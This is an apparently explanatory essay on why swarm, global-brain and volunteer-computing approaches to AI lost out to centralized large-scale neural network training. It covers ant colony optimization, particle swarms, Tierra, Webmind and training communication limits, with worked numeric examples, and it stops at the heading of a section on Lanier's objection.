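# Why distributed, emergent approaches to AI lost to centralized large-scale training

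## Background: what "distributed" and "centralized" mean in AI

From the 1990s to the 2010s, several groups of researchers expected machine intelligence to come from many interacting parts. Some built swarms of simple programs or robots that follow local rules. Others thought the internet and its users would form a "global brain". Still others designed societies of software agents, which are programs that perceive, decide and act by themselves. Volunteer computing, which runs a project on computers lent by the public over the internet, seemed to offer anyone with a good idea the power of a supercomputer.

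The most capable AI systems of 2026 are single large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train them on densely packed chips in data centers. Why did this approach replace attempts to get intelligence from many interacting parts?

### Three senses of "distributed"

Why distributed approaches lost depends on what "distributed" means, and people use the word in at least three ways. It can refer to hardware, when computers in distant locations work on one task, whoever owns them. It can refer to control, when no single owner or program decides what the parts do. It can also refer to emergent abilities, which a whole system has but none of its separately acting parts has, and which no one directly designed into it.

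Other fields have had the same trouble. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain Ethereum, complained in a 2017 essay, which the think tank FEE republished, that people in his field used "decentralized" constantly and defined it badly. He asked how many computers make up a system, how many people or organizations control them, and whether the system looks like one object or an amorphous swarm. His test for the last question was to cut the system in half and see whether both halves keep running. Blockchains have many computers and no single controller, but they maintain one agreed record, so he counted them as centralized on that axis. (A neural network does no better on his test. Take away half its layers and the rest generally stops working.)

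In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose narrower terms for AI training. They call training "distributed" when one entity coordinates it across physically distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the computers and no central entity coordinates them. Their chart sorts models by the number of sites and the number of contributing parties. One party trained Grok 3 at one site, while OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers under its own control. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, had many sites and many contributors. The chart has only a question mark in the box for many parties pooling their chips at one site. Kryś and colleagues add that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised, so even INTELLECT-1 is an imperfect example of dispersed control.

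An ant colony has dispersed control and an emergent ability. *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* (Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon, 2012) describes harvester ants in New Mexico, which lose water whenever they forage for seeds in the desert, so the colony does better when more ants go out at times of plentiful food. No ant surveys the food supply or gives orders. A forager almost always searches until it finds a seed, so ants return faster when seeds are common. An ant waiting in the entrance tunnel leaves sooner when it touches antennae with more returning foragers. In 62 trials, the researchers blocked returning foragers from entering the nest for a few minutes and filmed the result. The flow of departing ants fell, then recovered after a lag.

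Their model of this behavior fits on one line:

*new departure rate = old rate + c × (foragers just returned) − q × (foragers just departed) − d*

In this rule, c is how much each returning ant raises the rate, q is how much the rate falls as the tunnel empties, d is a slow decay, and the rate never drops below a small minimum. Simulated departures followed real returns at least as closely as the real departures did. The researchers chose the best c separately for each trial and set d to zero, so the match shows that a rule this simple is enough to produce the pattern, but not that ants follow exactly this rule. The foragers are spread across the desert, but the contact that regulates them happens in a tunnel 5 to 10 centimeters long.

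SETI@home ran on distributed hardware under largely centralized control. The University of California, Berkeley, launched the volunteer project in 1999 to search radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations. At its peak it had roughly a million active participants (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025, *SETI@home*). The Berkeley team cut the recordings into 107-second pieces, and the volunteers' machines fetched them from a central server and ran the team's analysis. The server had each piece processed on two machines and accepted the result only if they agreed, though it later exempted machines with a good record from most of this checking. Volunteers could quit, and some wrote faster versions of the program, but they did not choose the task. The project was not emergent either, since no piece of the work depended on another and one home computer could have done the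 whole analysis given enough time.

Computer scientists have traditionally used "distributed computing" to mean many processors sharing one job, which includes a data center with 100,000 chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that every frontier model (a model among the most capable of its time) now needs many chips, so this definition no longer distinguishes one frontier model from another. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta links more than 100,000 GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI arithmetic. That many chips often need more than one building, so Meta joins neighboring buildings into a single network. One company owns all of it, and one training job determines what every chip does and when. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, dates the first site with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to September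 2024. By late May 2026, the largest site had the computing power of about 760,000.

Teams of AI agents are hard to classify as distributed or centralized. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but the machines' location didn't matter to the design because they all reached the outside through one gateway. Anthropic controlled the whole arrangement. It supplied 60 statements to prove and 47 results from an earlier proof, and it made one agent the lead and the other 999 helpers.

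The proof was arguably an emergent ability. Beyond a one-sentence sketch of the classical route from Anthropic, a list of statements with supporting material, and a split into lead and helpers, the agents had no instructions on how to prove the theorem or organize themselves. They claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. But they all ran the same model, so each agent already had whatever mathematical skill the team had. Structure from outside also mattered. In Anthropic's earlier attempts at the theorem, agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively until the researchers moved them to a platform that recorded which pieces remained unproved. Agent teams also differ from ant colonies in how they cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as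 tools, much like subroutines, with a defined request and a defined reply, but struggle when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers.

### One step of training

Home computers could analyze radio recordings without contacting one another, but chips training a neural network together must communicate, as a single training step shows.

A toy network with two parameters, w and b, predicts w × x + b for an input x. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 3, and the parameters start at w = 0.5 and b = 0. The prediction is 1, and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is the list of rates at which the error changes as each parameter increases. Calculus gives 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8 for w and 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 for b. Both numbers are negative, so raising either parameter slightly would reduce the error, and w has the stronger effect. The last step is to shift each parameter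 a little in the direction opposite to its gradient entry. Subtracting 0.05 times each entry gives w = 0.9 and b = 0.2. The new prediction is 2, and the error falls to 1.

Language models learn in the same way, but with billions of parameters instead of two. The input is a stretch of text, the prediction is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the error is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Computing each entry of the gradient separately would be impractical at this size, so training uses backpropagation, which passes the error backward through the network and computes the entire gradient with about twice the arithmetic of the prediction.

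The work of training is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP, and the backward pass adds 4 more. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 10²² FLOP, the figure given in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Korpela and colleagues count about 6 × 10²³ operations by SETI@home's machines over the project's life, ten times as many. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 800 times SETI@home's total.

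No single chip could finish such a job in a useful time, so developers divide it. In the most common scheme, groups of chips hold identical copies of the model. Each copy computes a gradient from its own share of a batch of text. The copies then exchange and average their gradients and all make the same change, so they remain identical. This is called synchronization, and in the standard method no copy can begin the next step until the exchange is finished. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes chips that update each other several times a second. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 rounds of synchronization.

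One limit on training across many chips is bandwidth, the amount of data that a link between them can carry per second. A gradient has one entry for every parameter, so larger models require chips to send more data. Epoch AI calculates that over a typical home upload connection of 60 megabits per second, the largest model that could synchronize in under ten minutes would have about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek v3.

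Latency, the time a message takes to arrive, matters most when a model is too big for one chip and developers must split the model as well as the data. Several chips may then share the work of one layer, and they often sit idle waiting for one another's partial results, so developers connect them with the fastest links they have. Si and colleagues report that in Meta's cluster, a message to another rack in the same zone takes 7 times as long as one within the rack, a message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Better communication software alone shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) similarly concludes that communication and integration were bigger obstacles than the chips' peak arithmetic speed in scaling training to 4,096 GPUs on the Swiss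 supercomputer Alps.

A language model's abilities are not emergent in the sense used here, because they do not arise from the interaction of separately acting parts, even though nobody writes them in by hand and no single parameter contains them. *The Ecology of Collective Behavior* (Gordon, 2014) lists networks of neurons, alongside ant colonies and bird flocks, among the natural systems that work without central control. But a model's parameters do not act separately in training, as ants do in a colony. A harvester ant responds to the ants it happens to meet, whereas a single procedure, chosen by the developer, computes every change to the parameters from one measure of error over the whole network. The resulting abilities may well surprise the model's makers, but they do not come from the interaction of independent parts that the distributed programs relied on.

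### What "lost" means

Distributed approaches lost in the sense that, by late 2026, centralized training (one model, one owner, closely connected chips) had produced the most capable general systems and drawn the money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products for hard technical work in software, science and engineering, both of which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Epoch AI, the largest models trained over the internet by the end of 2025 had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models at the time. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent startups in decentralized training had raised about $145 million in total. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a single data center, the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at $35 billion.

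The ideas behind distributed AI could still be right even though they lost. Ant colonies regulate themselves without a leader, and SETI@home analyzed its recordings. Centralized approaches also had more than two hundred times the funding, which makes it hard to treat the gap in ability as a fair test of the ideas. Centralized developers have since adopted some of these ideas. Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data center, and a thousand agents, each running a centrally trained model, produced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

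The two lines of work overlapped for decades:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularize backpropagation; Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* describes the mind as a collection of simple agents |
| 1992 | Marco Dorigo's doctoral thesis turns the trail-laying of ants into a method for solving route-planning problems |
| 1996 | The first volunteer computing project starts, a search for large prime numbers |
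| 1999 | SETI@home launches |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network that ran on two graphics chips during training, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind modern language models |
| 2020 | Folding@home, a volunteer project in biology, passes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s; OpenAI presents GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
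| 2024 | The Colossus 1 data center reaches the power of 100,000 H100 chips; Prime Intellect trains INTELLECT-1 over the internet |
| 2026 | A team of 1,000 Claude agents proves Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 28.7 hours |

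## Swarm intelligence: many simple agents following local rules

In the late 1980s a loose group of engineers, roboticists and biologists began trying to build machines that work the way ant colonies do.

Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the term "swarm intelligence" in 1989, while simulating groups of very simple robots. According to *Swarm robotics* (Şahin, 2005), Beni coined it as a "buzz word". ADTmag's *Swarm Intelligence* (2001) gives his first definition as "a property of systems of non-intelligent robots exhibiting collectively intelligent behavior". By "intelligent", Beni and Wang meant roughly that the group creates order nobody could feasibly have predicted.

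Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to central planning inside a single robot. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot should keep checking the world instead of maintaining a model of it. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and perceive well, then added reasoning and language relatively quickly, so Brooks concluded that reasoning was the easier part. One of his laboratory's robots, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting soda cans. The module that spotted a can drove the robot up to it but sent no message to the arm. The arm's controller started reaching when it sensed that the wheels had stopped.

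The broadest claims came from Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired* magazine. In *Out of Control* (1994), he credited swarms with adapting to new conditions, evolving, surviving the loss of parts, growing without limit and producing novelty. He acknowledged that they also waste effort, start slowly, and are hard to predict and understand. "Wherever the word 'emergent' appears, there disappears human control," he wrote. He recommended "clockware" for jobs that need control and "swarmware" for jobs that need adaptability, and expected most jobs to need some of each. But he also held that a network is the only kind of organization capable of unguided learning.

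Eric Bonabeau, Marco Dorigo and Guy Theraulaz turned these ideas into a research field with their 1999 book *Swarm Intelligence*. They widened Beni's term to cover any algorithm or problem-solving device inspired by social insects or other animal societies. In *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (2000), they called the approach a major new paradigm and named neural networks as its closest relative. They reasoned that an ant colony is also a web of connected units, except that the units move and the connections keep changing.

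### Ant colony optimization

The field's best-known method began with an experiment on Argentine ants, which mark their paths with a chemical called pheromone and prefer paths that already carry it. Biologists connected a nest to a food source with a two-branched bridge, one branch twice as long as the other. The first ants to return had taken the short branch both ways, so it gained pheromone first and attracted more ants. The colony settled on the short branch in most of the 14 trials. In 18 other trials, the biologists added the short branch 30 minutes late, and the colony stayed with the long one, which it had already marked.

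Dorigo applied the idea to the traveling-salesman problem: find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Each simulated ant builds a whole tour, choosing its next city at random with these odds:

*chance of going from i to j = τ(i,j)^α × (1/d(i,j))^β ÷ (the sum of the same product over all unvisited cities)*

Here τ is the pheromone on the link between two cities and d is its length. The exponents α and β set how much each of them counts. When all the ants have finished, the program updates every link:

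*new τ = (1 − ρ) × old τ + (the sum of Q/L over the ants that used the link)*

The evaporation rate ρ is the share of pheromone that disappears each round. L is the length of an ant's whole tour and Q is a constant, so ants with shorter tours leave more pheromone.

An example with two routes, of lengths 1 and 2, shows the effect. Suppose that 100 ants travel each round, both routes start with 100 units of pheromone, half of it evaporates each round, and Q is 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the ants respond only to pheromone, and we assume they divide exactly according to the odds. In round 1, 50 ants take each route. Evaporation leaves 50 units on each route, and the ants add 50 to the short one and 25 to the long one.

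| Round | Pheromone, short route | Pheromone, long route | Ants on short route | Ants on long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 75 | 57 | 43 |
| 3 | 107 | 59 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 | 118 | 48 | 71 | 29 |
| 5 | 130 | 38 | 77 | 23 |
| 10 | 177 | 12 | 94 | 6 |

No ant compares the two routes. The comparison happens in the pheromone, which the ants share.

Evaporation lets the colony recover from a bad start. If the short route begins with 10 units of pheromone and the long one with 190, only 5 ants take the short route in round 1. By round 10, 57 of them do. Without evaporation, only 13 would. Real pheromone lasts too long for this, and Bonabeau and colleagues note that programmers had to raise the evaporation rate beyond what is biologically plausible.

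The simplest version performs poorly on large problems. In 1997 Dorigo and Luca Maria Gambardella published results for a stronger one. On a standard problem with 532 cities, its best tour was 1.7% longer than the shortest possible. After they added a conventional local search, which improves a finished tour by swapping links, the average tour was about 0.1% too long on that problem and about 0.4% too long on one with 783 cities. A rival genetic algorithm, which combines the best tours found so far to make new ones, came within 0.03% of the shortest tour on both.

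Mathematicians with specialized methods had already found and proved the exact answer to the 532-city problem in 1987. They did the same for 13,509 American cities in 1998 and for a problem with 85,900 points in 2006. Ant algorithms did better on messier tasks. In 2000 Bonabeau and colleagues rated their method the best available heuristic (a method that finds good answers without guaranteeing the best) for the sequential ordering problem, in which some stops must come before others. They also reported that other heuristics beat it on problems generated uniformly at random. Pheromone builds up on links that many good tours share, and a random problem may have few such links.

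### Particle swarms

James Kennedy, a social psychologist, and Russell Eberhart, an engineer, took flocking birds as their model. In their particle swarm method (1995), each particle is a candidate solution, a list of numbers that moves through the space of possible lists. It remembers the best position it has found and knows the best that any particle has found. At every step,

*new velocity = old velocity + 2 × r₁ × (own best − position) + 2 × r₂ × (group's best − position)*

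and the particle then moves by its new velocity. The numbers r₁ and r₂ are random, between 0 and 1. A particle at 2 with velocity 1, whose own best is 3 and whose group's best is 5, gets a velocity of 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 if both random numbers are 0.5. It lands at 7, past both targets. Kennedy and Eberhart wanted particles to overshoot about half the time, so that they would explore the far side.

One of the first tests of particle swarm optimization was to train a neural network with 13 parameters, and the swarm did about as well as backpropagation. Backpropagation computes how the error changes with each parameter, whereas each particle gets only one score for its whole set of parameters. This lack of information hardly matters with 13 parameters but is an enormous disadvantage with billions, so the result doesn't carry over to large networks.

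### A thousand robots

Swarm intelligence originally dealt with robots, which proved harder to work with than algorithms. Şahin requires that a robot swarm's coordination work over a wide range of group sizes, but until 2014 most real swarms had between 10 and 50 members. That year Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard ran a swarm of 1,024 robots. These robots, called Kilobots, are about 3 centimeters wide and move using vibrating motors. Each exchanges infrared messages with others up to 10 centimeters away and can sense a neighbor's distance but not its direction.

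The swarm assembled itself into two different shapes without human intervention, taking about 12 hours for each. No central computer directed the robots, but every robot carried the same program, which included a picture of the finished shape, and the researchers placed four "seed" robots to mark where the shape should form. Robots on the outside of the crowd crawled around its edge until they reached the seeds. Each then calculated its coordinates from its distances to at least three neighbors that already had theirs. It compared those coordinates with the picture, moved into the shape, and stopped when it was about to leave again or had joined its layer. Robots also detected faults, such as a stuck motor, that their neighbors could not detect in themselves.

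This dispersed control coped well with cheap, unreliable parts. The researchers chose the shape, but nobody had planned the traffic jams behind slow robots or the jagged edges that formed where passing robots knocked into waiting ones. Rubenstein hoped that later swarms would act more like fire ants, which form a bridge when they reach water without having a picture of one to follow. In National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots*, he called that "a whole other level of intelligence" and said that roboticists did not really understand how to do it.

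### Tierra's reserve on the internet

Thomas Ray, a tropical biologist, did not want to specify the result in advance. His system Tierra, which he first ran around 1990, filled a simulated computer with small programs that copied themselves, sometimes with errors, and competed for processor time and memory. Parasites and forms of social behavior soon evolved, but the programs stayed tiny. Ray (1995) explained in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* that, in a single machine, a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copies itself quickly will outcompete a longer, more sophisticated one.

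Ray's solution was to let the programs evolve in a more complex environment. Volunteers would donate idle processor time on thousands of computers, and the programs would move among these machines over the internet. Since people use their computers by day, a program might do best by migrating around the planet to stay on the night side. Programs would need to sense which machines were free and avoid crowding onto the same one. Ray hoped to set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution more than 500 million years ago that produced most major groups of animals. "Digital naturalists" would then explore the reserve, and companies could domesticate useful species and sterilize them before sale.

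Ray's *Evolution of Complexity* traces the richness of animal life to cells that took on different jobs, so he wrote an ancestor program with separate parts for reproducing and for sensing conditions on other machines. In early tests in 1996, more than 90% of migrating programs got lost, even on a local network, and evolution quickly favored those that didn't migrate. In tests through January 1997, simpler programs that chose their destination at random displaced the ancestors, which compared machines before choosing.

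A redesigned ancestor with ten "cells", eight for sensing and two for reproducing, did better. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes descendants with a variety of methods for finding processor time. Ray had not written the new methods himself; they evolved. Ray (1998) also reported that some genes were duplicated and then diverged, a process that biologists consider important in the evolution of complex animals. But the results still fell far short of the explosion he had hoped for.

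### What the designer supplies

In ant colony optimization, a person has to do much of the design work before the algorithm runs. Someone must describe the problem as a set of links to choose among and decide how to score a finished solution. Bonabeau and colleagues also found that the ants do better with a built-in hint about which links look good. Their typical settings are α = 1 for the weight on the trail and β = 5 for the weight on the hint, which make a link 32 times as attractive as one twice its length before any trail exists.

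A colony can store a lot of information. With 532 cities, it adjusts 141,246 pheromone values, more than twice the number of parameters in LeNet-5, a 1998 neural network that read handwritten digits. But each value is about the link between two particular cities, so the colony has to start from nothing on a new map, whereas LeNet-5 could read digits in handwriting it had never seen.

Developers choose the measure of success for a language model as well as for a swarm, so a goal set by a designer does not in itself limit what a system can do, but the language model's goal is much broader. Scoring a swarm on the length of a tour rewards only shorter tours, while predicting the next token across a vast range of text rewards grammar, facts and reasoning. The network forms its own internal representation of whatever helps it predict.

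Ray's experience suggests that removing the designer's goal doesn't remove the limit on what can evolve. Evolution then favors whatever the environment rewards, which in Tierra was copying and finding processor time. Ray anticipated this limit. He thought his organisms might make good network agents but were unlikely to learn to recognize voices or images, because they would rarely encounter any.

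A designer who knows what the group should achieve still has to find rules for the individuals that bring it about. The *Epilogue* of the 1999 book *Swarm Intelligence* calls this the "inverse" problem and compares it to training a neural network. It suggests trying billions of different swarms, or letting a genetic algorithm search for a good one, and describes the general problem as extremely hard. Swarm designers had no general method comparable to backpropagation in neural networks for working out which rule, in which agent, deserved the credit for a result. *Collective Complexity out of Individual Simplicity*, a review of the book by Martinoli, a roboticist in the field, found that taking ideas from biology still depended entirely on the intuition and imagination of a few researchers.

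### Metaphors and the defenders' reply

Over the next decade, researchers published optimization methods named after bees, fireflies, bats, flowing water and jazz musicians. Kenneth Sörensen, an operations researcher at the University of Antwerp, criticized this literature in *Metaheuristics—the metaphor exposed* (2015). He argued that methods presented with new metaphors were often old ones, and that outperforming a few other methods on standard problems did nothing to explain why a method worked. One of his examples was harmony search, the method based on jazz musicians. Dennis Weyland had shown in 2010 that it was a special case of evolution strategies, a technique from the 1960s.

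Sörensen's criticism is strongest against the imitators. Ant colony optimization had a distinct mechanism, and its inventors had compared it with other methods on standard problems and reported where it failed. Dorigo came to agree with much of the criticism. In 2019 he and two colleagues showed that the main parts of "intelligent water drops", a popular newer method, were simplifications or special cases of ant colony optimization.

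Defenders of swarm methods reply that these methods were built for optimization and robustness and should be judged on those goals. *Swarm intelligence* (Dorigo and Birattari, 2007) defines the field by decentralized control and self-organization, with no mention of human-like abilities. The field's best evidence for robustness comes from routing messages through a network, where conditions change constantly and any machine may fail. AntNet sends small ant-like programs through the network to reinforce fast routes. When a burst of traffic saturated a simulated network, AntNet delivered as much data as the best competing methods, with much shorter delays. Bonabeau and colleagues still wanted intensive tests on real networks, though by then a Swiss company was routing gasoline trucks with an ant algorithm. Engineers still use these methods, and MATLAB, a standard program for technical computing,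 includes a particle swarm solver.

That is a good defense of Dorigo's algorithms, but it doesn't support Kelly's claim that only a network can learn without guidance, or Ray's hope that evolution would write software beyond anything people could design. Kelly and Ray were predicting where complex intelligence would come from, and an algorithm that finds better truck routes isn't evidence for those predictions.

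## The global brain: intelligence from the internet and its users

Ray's digital organisms had to evolve all their abilities, but the internet they moved through already connected millions of intelligent users. Several thinkers expected these people and their machines to form a "global brain", a network that is intelligent as a whole.

The idea of a global brain is older than the internet. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen recounts that the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain" in 1938, a permanent encyclopedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone could consult. Wells hoped it would lead to world peace. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French priest and paleontologist, believed that evolution makes life steadily more complex and more conscious. He expected human thought to merge into a "noosphere", a single thinking layer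 around the Earth. In 1982 the British physicist Peter Russell named the idea the "global brain" and recommended meditation to bring humanity closer together.

Gottfried Mayer-Kress and Barczys applied the idea to the internet in 1995. They argued that a complex system can jump to a new level of organization once it has enough parts and the parts communicate fast enough. They compared the brain's neurons, which they put at 10 billion, with a world population heading toward the same number. Heylighen dismissed this as a coarse analogy, since the accepted count of neurons had risen to about 100 billion. He also thought that people who expected a brain to appear once everyone communicated more were thinking wishfully and needed to explain how it would work.

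### Heylighen's case

A central institution would have run Wells's encyclopedia. Heylighen's global brain consists of all the people on the planet, their computers and the links between them, and he wrote that "no individual, organization or machine is in control of this system." Its knowledge is spread over all the parts, and its intelligence emerges from their interactions.

Heylighen acknowledged that evolution rarely merges separate creatures into larger wholes, as it did when single cells gave rise to animals, because free riders can live off the efforts of others. Selfish people could pose the same problem for a global brain, but he thought the web made it much easier to solve. Knowledge isn't used up when people share it, and someone who posts a program or an essay gets reputation, feedback and corrections in return, so even a selfish person can benefit from contributing.

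Contributors also don't need anyone to coordinate them, because they can respond to what others have left behind. Biologists call this stigmergy, and the pheromone trails of ants are the standard example. On Wikipedia, one person writes a few lines, another fixes a mistake, and a third adds a section. By 2010 volunteers working this way had written more than 3 million articles in English. Heylighen considered Wikipedia close to the world memory that Wells wanted, but still far from a brain, which also has to learn and solve problems.

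### A web that learns from clicks

Links between web pages normally change only when somebody edits a page. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, proposed that links should strengthen with use, as connections between neurons do when the neurons are active together. Every link has a strength, and each page shows its strongest links first. When a user goes from page A to page B and then to page C, three rules apply:

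- Frequency: add 1 to each link the user followed, A → B and B → C.
- Transitivity: add 0.5 to the shortcut A → C.
- Symmetry: add 0.3 to each link in the reverse direction, B → A and C → B.

Suppose two visitors go from "mind" to "thought" to "idea", and all these links start with a strength of about zero. The shortcut from "mind" to "idea" now has a strength of 1, although nobody has clicked it. If that is enough to put it on the visible list for "mind", a third visitor can go straight from "mind" to "idea".

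| Link | After visitor 1 | After visitor 2 | After visitor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mind → thought | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| thought → idea | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| mind → idea | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| thought → mind | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| idea → thought | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| idea → mind | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Transitivity and symmetry propose new links, and frequency then rewards the ones that people use.

Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules in 1995 on a network of 150 common English nouns. Each noun's page listed the ten words with the strongest links from it, and the links began with small random strengths. Visitors started at a random noun and clicked the listed word they associated with it most strongly, then did the same on the next page. They could ask for ten more words, but few did. The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with more than 600 volunteers from the internet, who averaged about ten clicks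 each. Only the second run used the symmetry rule.

After 4,200 clicks across the network, the top words in the list for "mind" had changed from the initial "table", "order" and "figure" to "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". Most nouns had joined clusters of related words after about 2,500 clicks, or 17 per noun. One cluster in the second run consisted of "age", "time", "century", "day", "evening", "moment", "period", "week" and "year". In that run, the rules had first proposed at least 6 of the 20 strongest links, which visitors then clicked.

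People tended to pick words near the top of a list, so a link that got ahead early by chance might have stayed ahead, as the long branch did for the Argentine ants. But the two runs began with different random links and still produced clusters that overlapped by 76%, though Bollen and Heylighen didn't consider two runs conclusive. They also found that visitors kept ending up among the same few abstract nouns, which left less popular words poorly connected, especially in the first run.

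The experiment showed that simple local rules can collect what many people know about how words are related. But any one visitor could have sorted the 150 nouns alone, so the network gained no ability that its parts lacked. The experiment also ran on a single server. On the real web, authors' links sit inside the text of their pages, and servers would have had to exchange new kinds of messages about where each visitor had been. Size would have been a problem too. A random list of ten has about a 1 in 15 chance of including any particular one of the other 149 nouns. With a million pages, the chance would be 1 in 100,000, so the network would depend heavily on links that authors had already made.

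In a companion paper, *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996), Heylighen and Bollen described how such a web could go on to think. A person whose dog keeps licking the mirror might search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror", but the useful page could be about animals that touch glass. Small programs would therefore spread "activation" from the search words along the links:

*activation of a page = the sum of (activation of each page that links to it × strength of that link)*

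If "dog" starts with an activation of 1 and has a link of strength 0.5 to "animal", then "animal" gets 0.5. Suppose "licking" activates "touching" and "mirror" activates "glass" in the same way. A page with links of strength 0.5 from "animal", "touching" and "glass" gets 0.75, while a page with such a link from "animal" alone gets 0.25. Heylighen and Bollen expected this method to answer "practically any question for which an answer somewhere exists". They expected the web to later discover rules that nobody had entered, such as that mirror-licking is a symptom of some nervous disease.

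One weakness is that a click shows only that somebody found a link promising, not that the page was correct, and popular mistakes get clicks too. Bollen and Heylighen saw the problem and suggested strengthening a link only if the reader stayed on the page for a while or followed another link from it.

Something like the learning web did appear, but inside companies. In 2023 Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, testified in the US antitrust case against the company about Navboost, a system that uses 13 months of users' clicks to help rank search results. The clicks of millions of people thus change the results everyone else sees, as Bollen and Heylighen had wanted, but Google owns the record of those clicks and decides how much they count.

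Heylighen and the American mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group in 1996 as a discussion list for people who had published on the subject. Principia Cybernetica's *PCP-news digest 1996-98* names nine members, including Russell and Mayer-Kress. Goertzel was struck by how little they disagreed about whether the web would become intelligent. The group held its first workshop in 2001 and became the Global Brain Institute in 2012, with money from the internet investor Yuri Milner. CLEA, the Brussels research center that housed the institute, lists histories, theories and models among its main publications, including a proposed network for matching what people offer with what others need. On his university page, Heylighen still says humanity is moving toward a higher level of distributed intelligence.

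### Webmind

In the late 1990s, Goertzel distinguished a "global societal mind", made up of people, from a "global Web mind", an intelligence in the network itself that people would at first interact with from outside. He thought the Web mind might be five to twenty years away. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), he argued that no one could build a global brain directly, but someone could write a program that read the internet, understood much of it and published new information. He hoped this would trigger a new form of intelligence across the whole network.

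His design treated a mind as many agents that act fairly independently, recognize patterns in one another and create new agents. The internet seemed ideal for this design because each computer could act as a neuron. He and five co-founders started a company, later called Webmind, which got its first money from one founder's family in early 1998. It planned to support itself by using parts of the unfinished system to predict financial markets from the news. A *Wall Street Journal* column brought in wealthy readers, and venture capital followed. One backer told potential investors that they would either become incredibly rich or have an interesting swindle to talk about at parties. At one point the company had 130 employees, 60 of them in Brazil.

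The engineers soon found that getting many computers to work together was a big job in itself, and that a useful system would need billions of agents. They then worked less on how agents interacted and more on designing specialized agents for reasoning, language, goals and so on. They had hoped the system would learn language by finding patterns in text. When this worked badly, they added grammatical rules written by linguists.

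A version with all the modules finally ran in early 2001, with millions of nodes and billions of links spread over many machines. It was hundreds of times too slow to begin teaching it. It also had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and it was too slow to run the many experiments needed to find good values for them.

By then the dot-com crash had scared off customers and investors. A foreign media company withdrew from a funding deal after eight months of negotiation, another round of investment fell through, and Webmind closed on April 2, 2001. In a notice, Webmind Inc. said the engine would show human-level intelligence when complete, which was scheduled for mid-2002.

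Goertzel blamed bad luck and the company's failure to prepare for it. Webmind had no product that was easy to sell, and it had learned too late how to market its software. He wished he had asked for five years of funding at the start. He believed the engine was three-quarters finished, and compared his team to rocket engineers who had run out of money just before fitting the nose cone. One programmer had just rewritten the core of the system in 5,000 lines of code, which Goertzel expected to run several orders of magnitude faster.

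Webmind closed when it did because it was short of money, but another few years probably would not have produced a thinking machine. Faster code would have sped up experiments, but like the swarm designers, the engineers had no equivalent of backpropagation for working out which of the hundreds of settings to change. Webmind had also given up on learning language from patterns in text, an approach that later succeeded in large language models, which used backpropagation and vastly more text and computing power.

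### Lanier's objection

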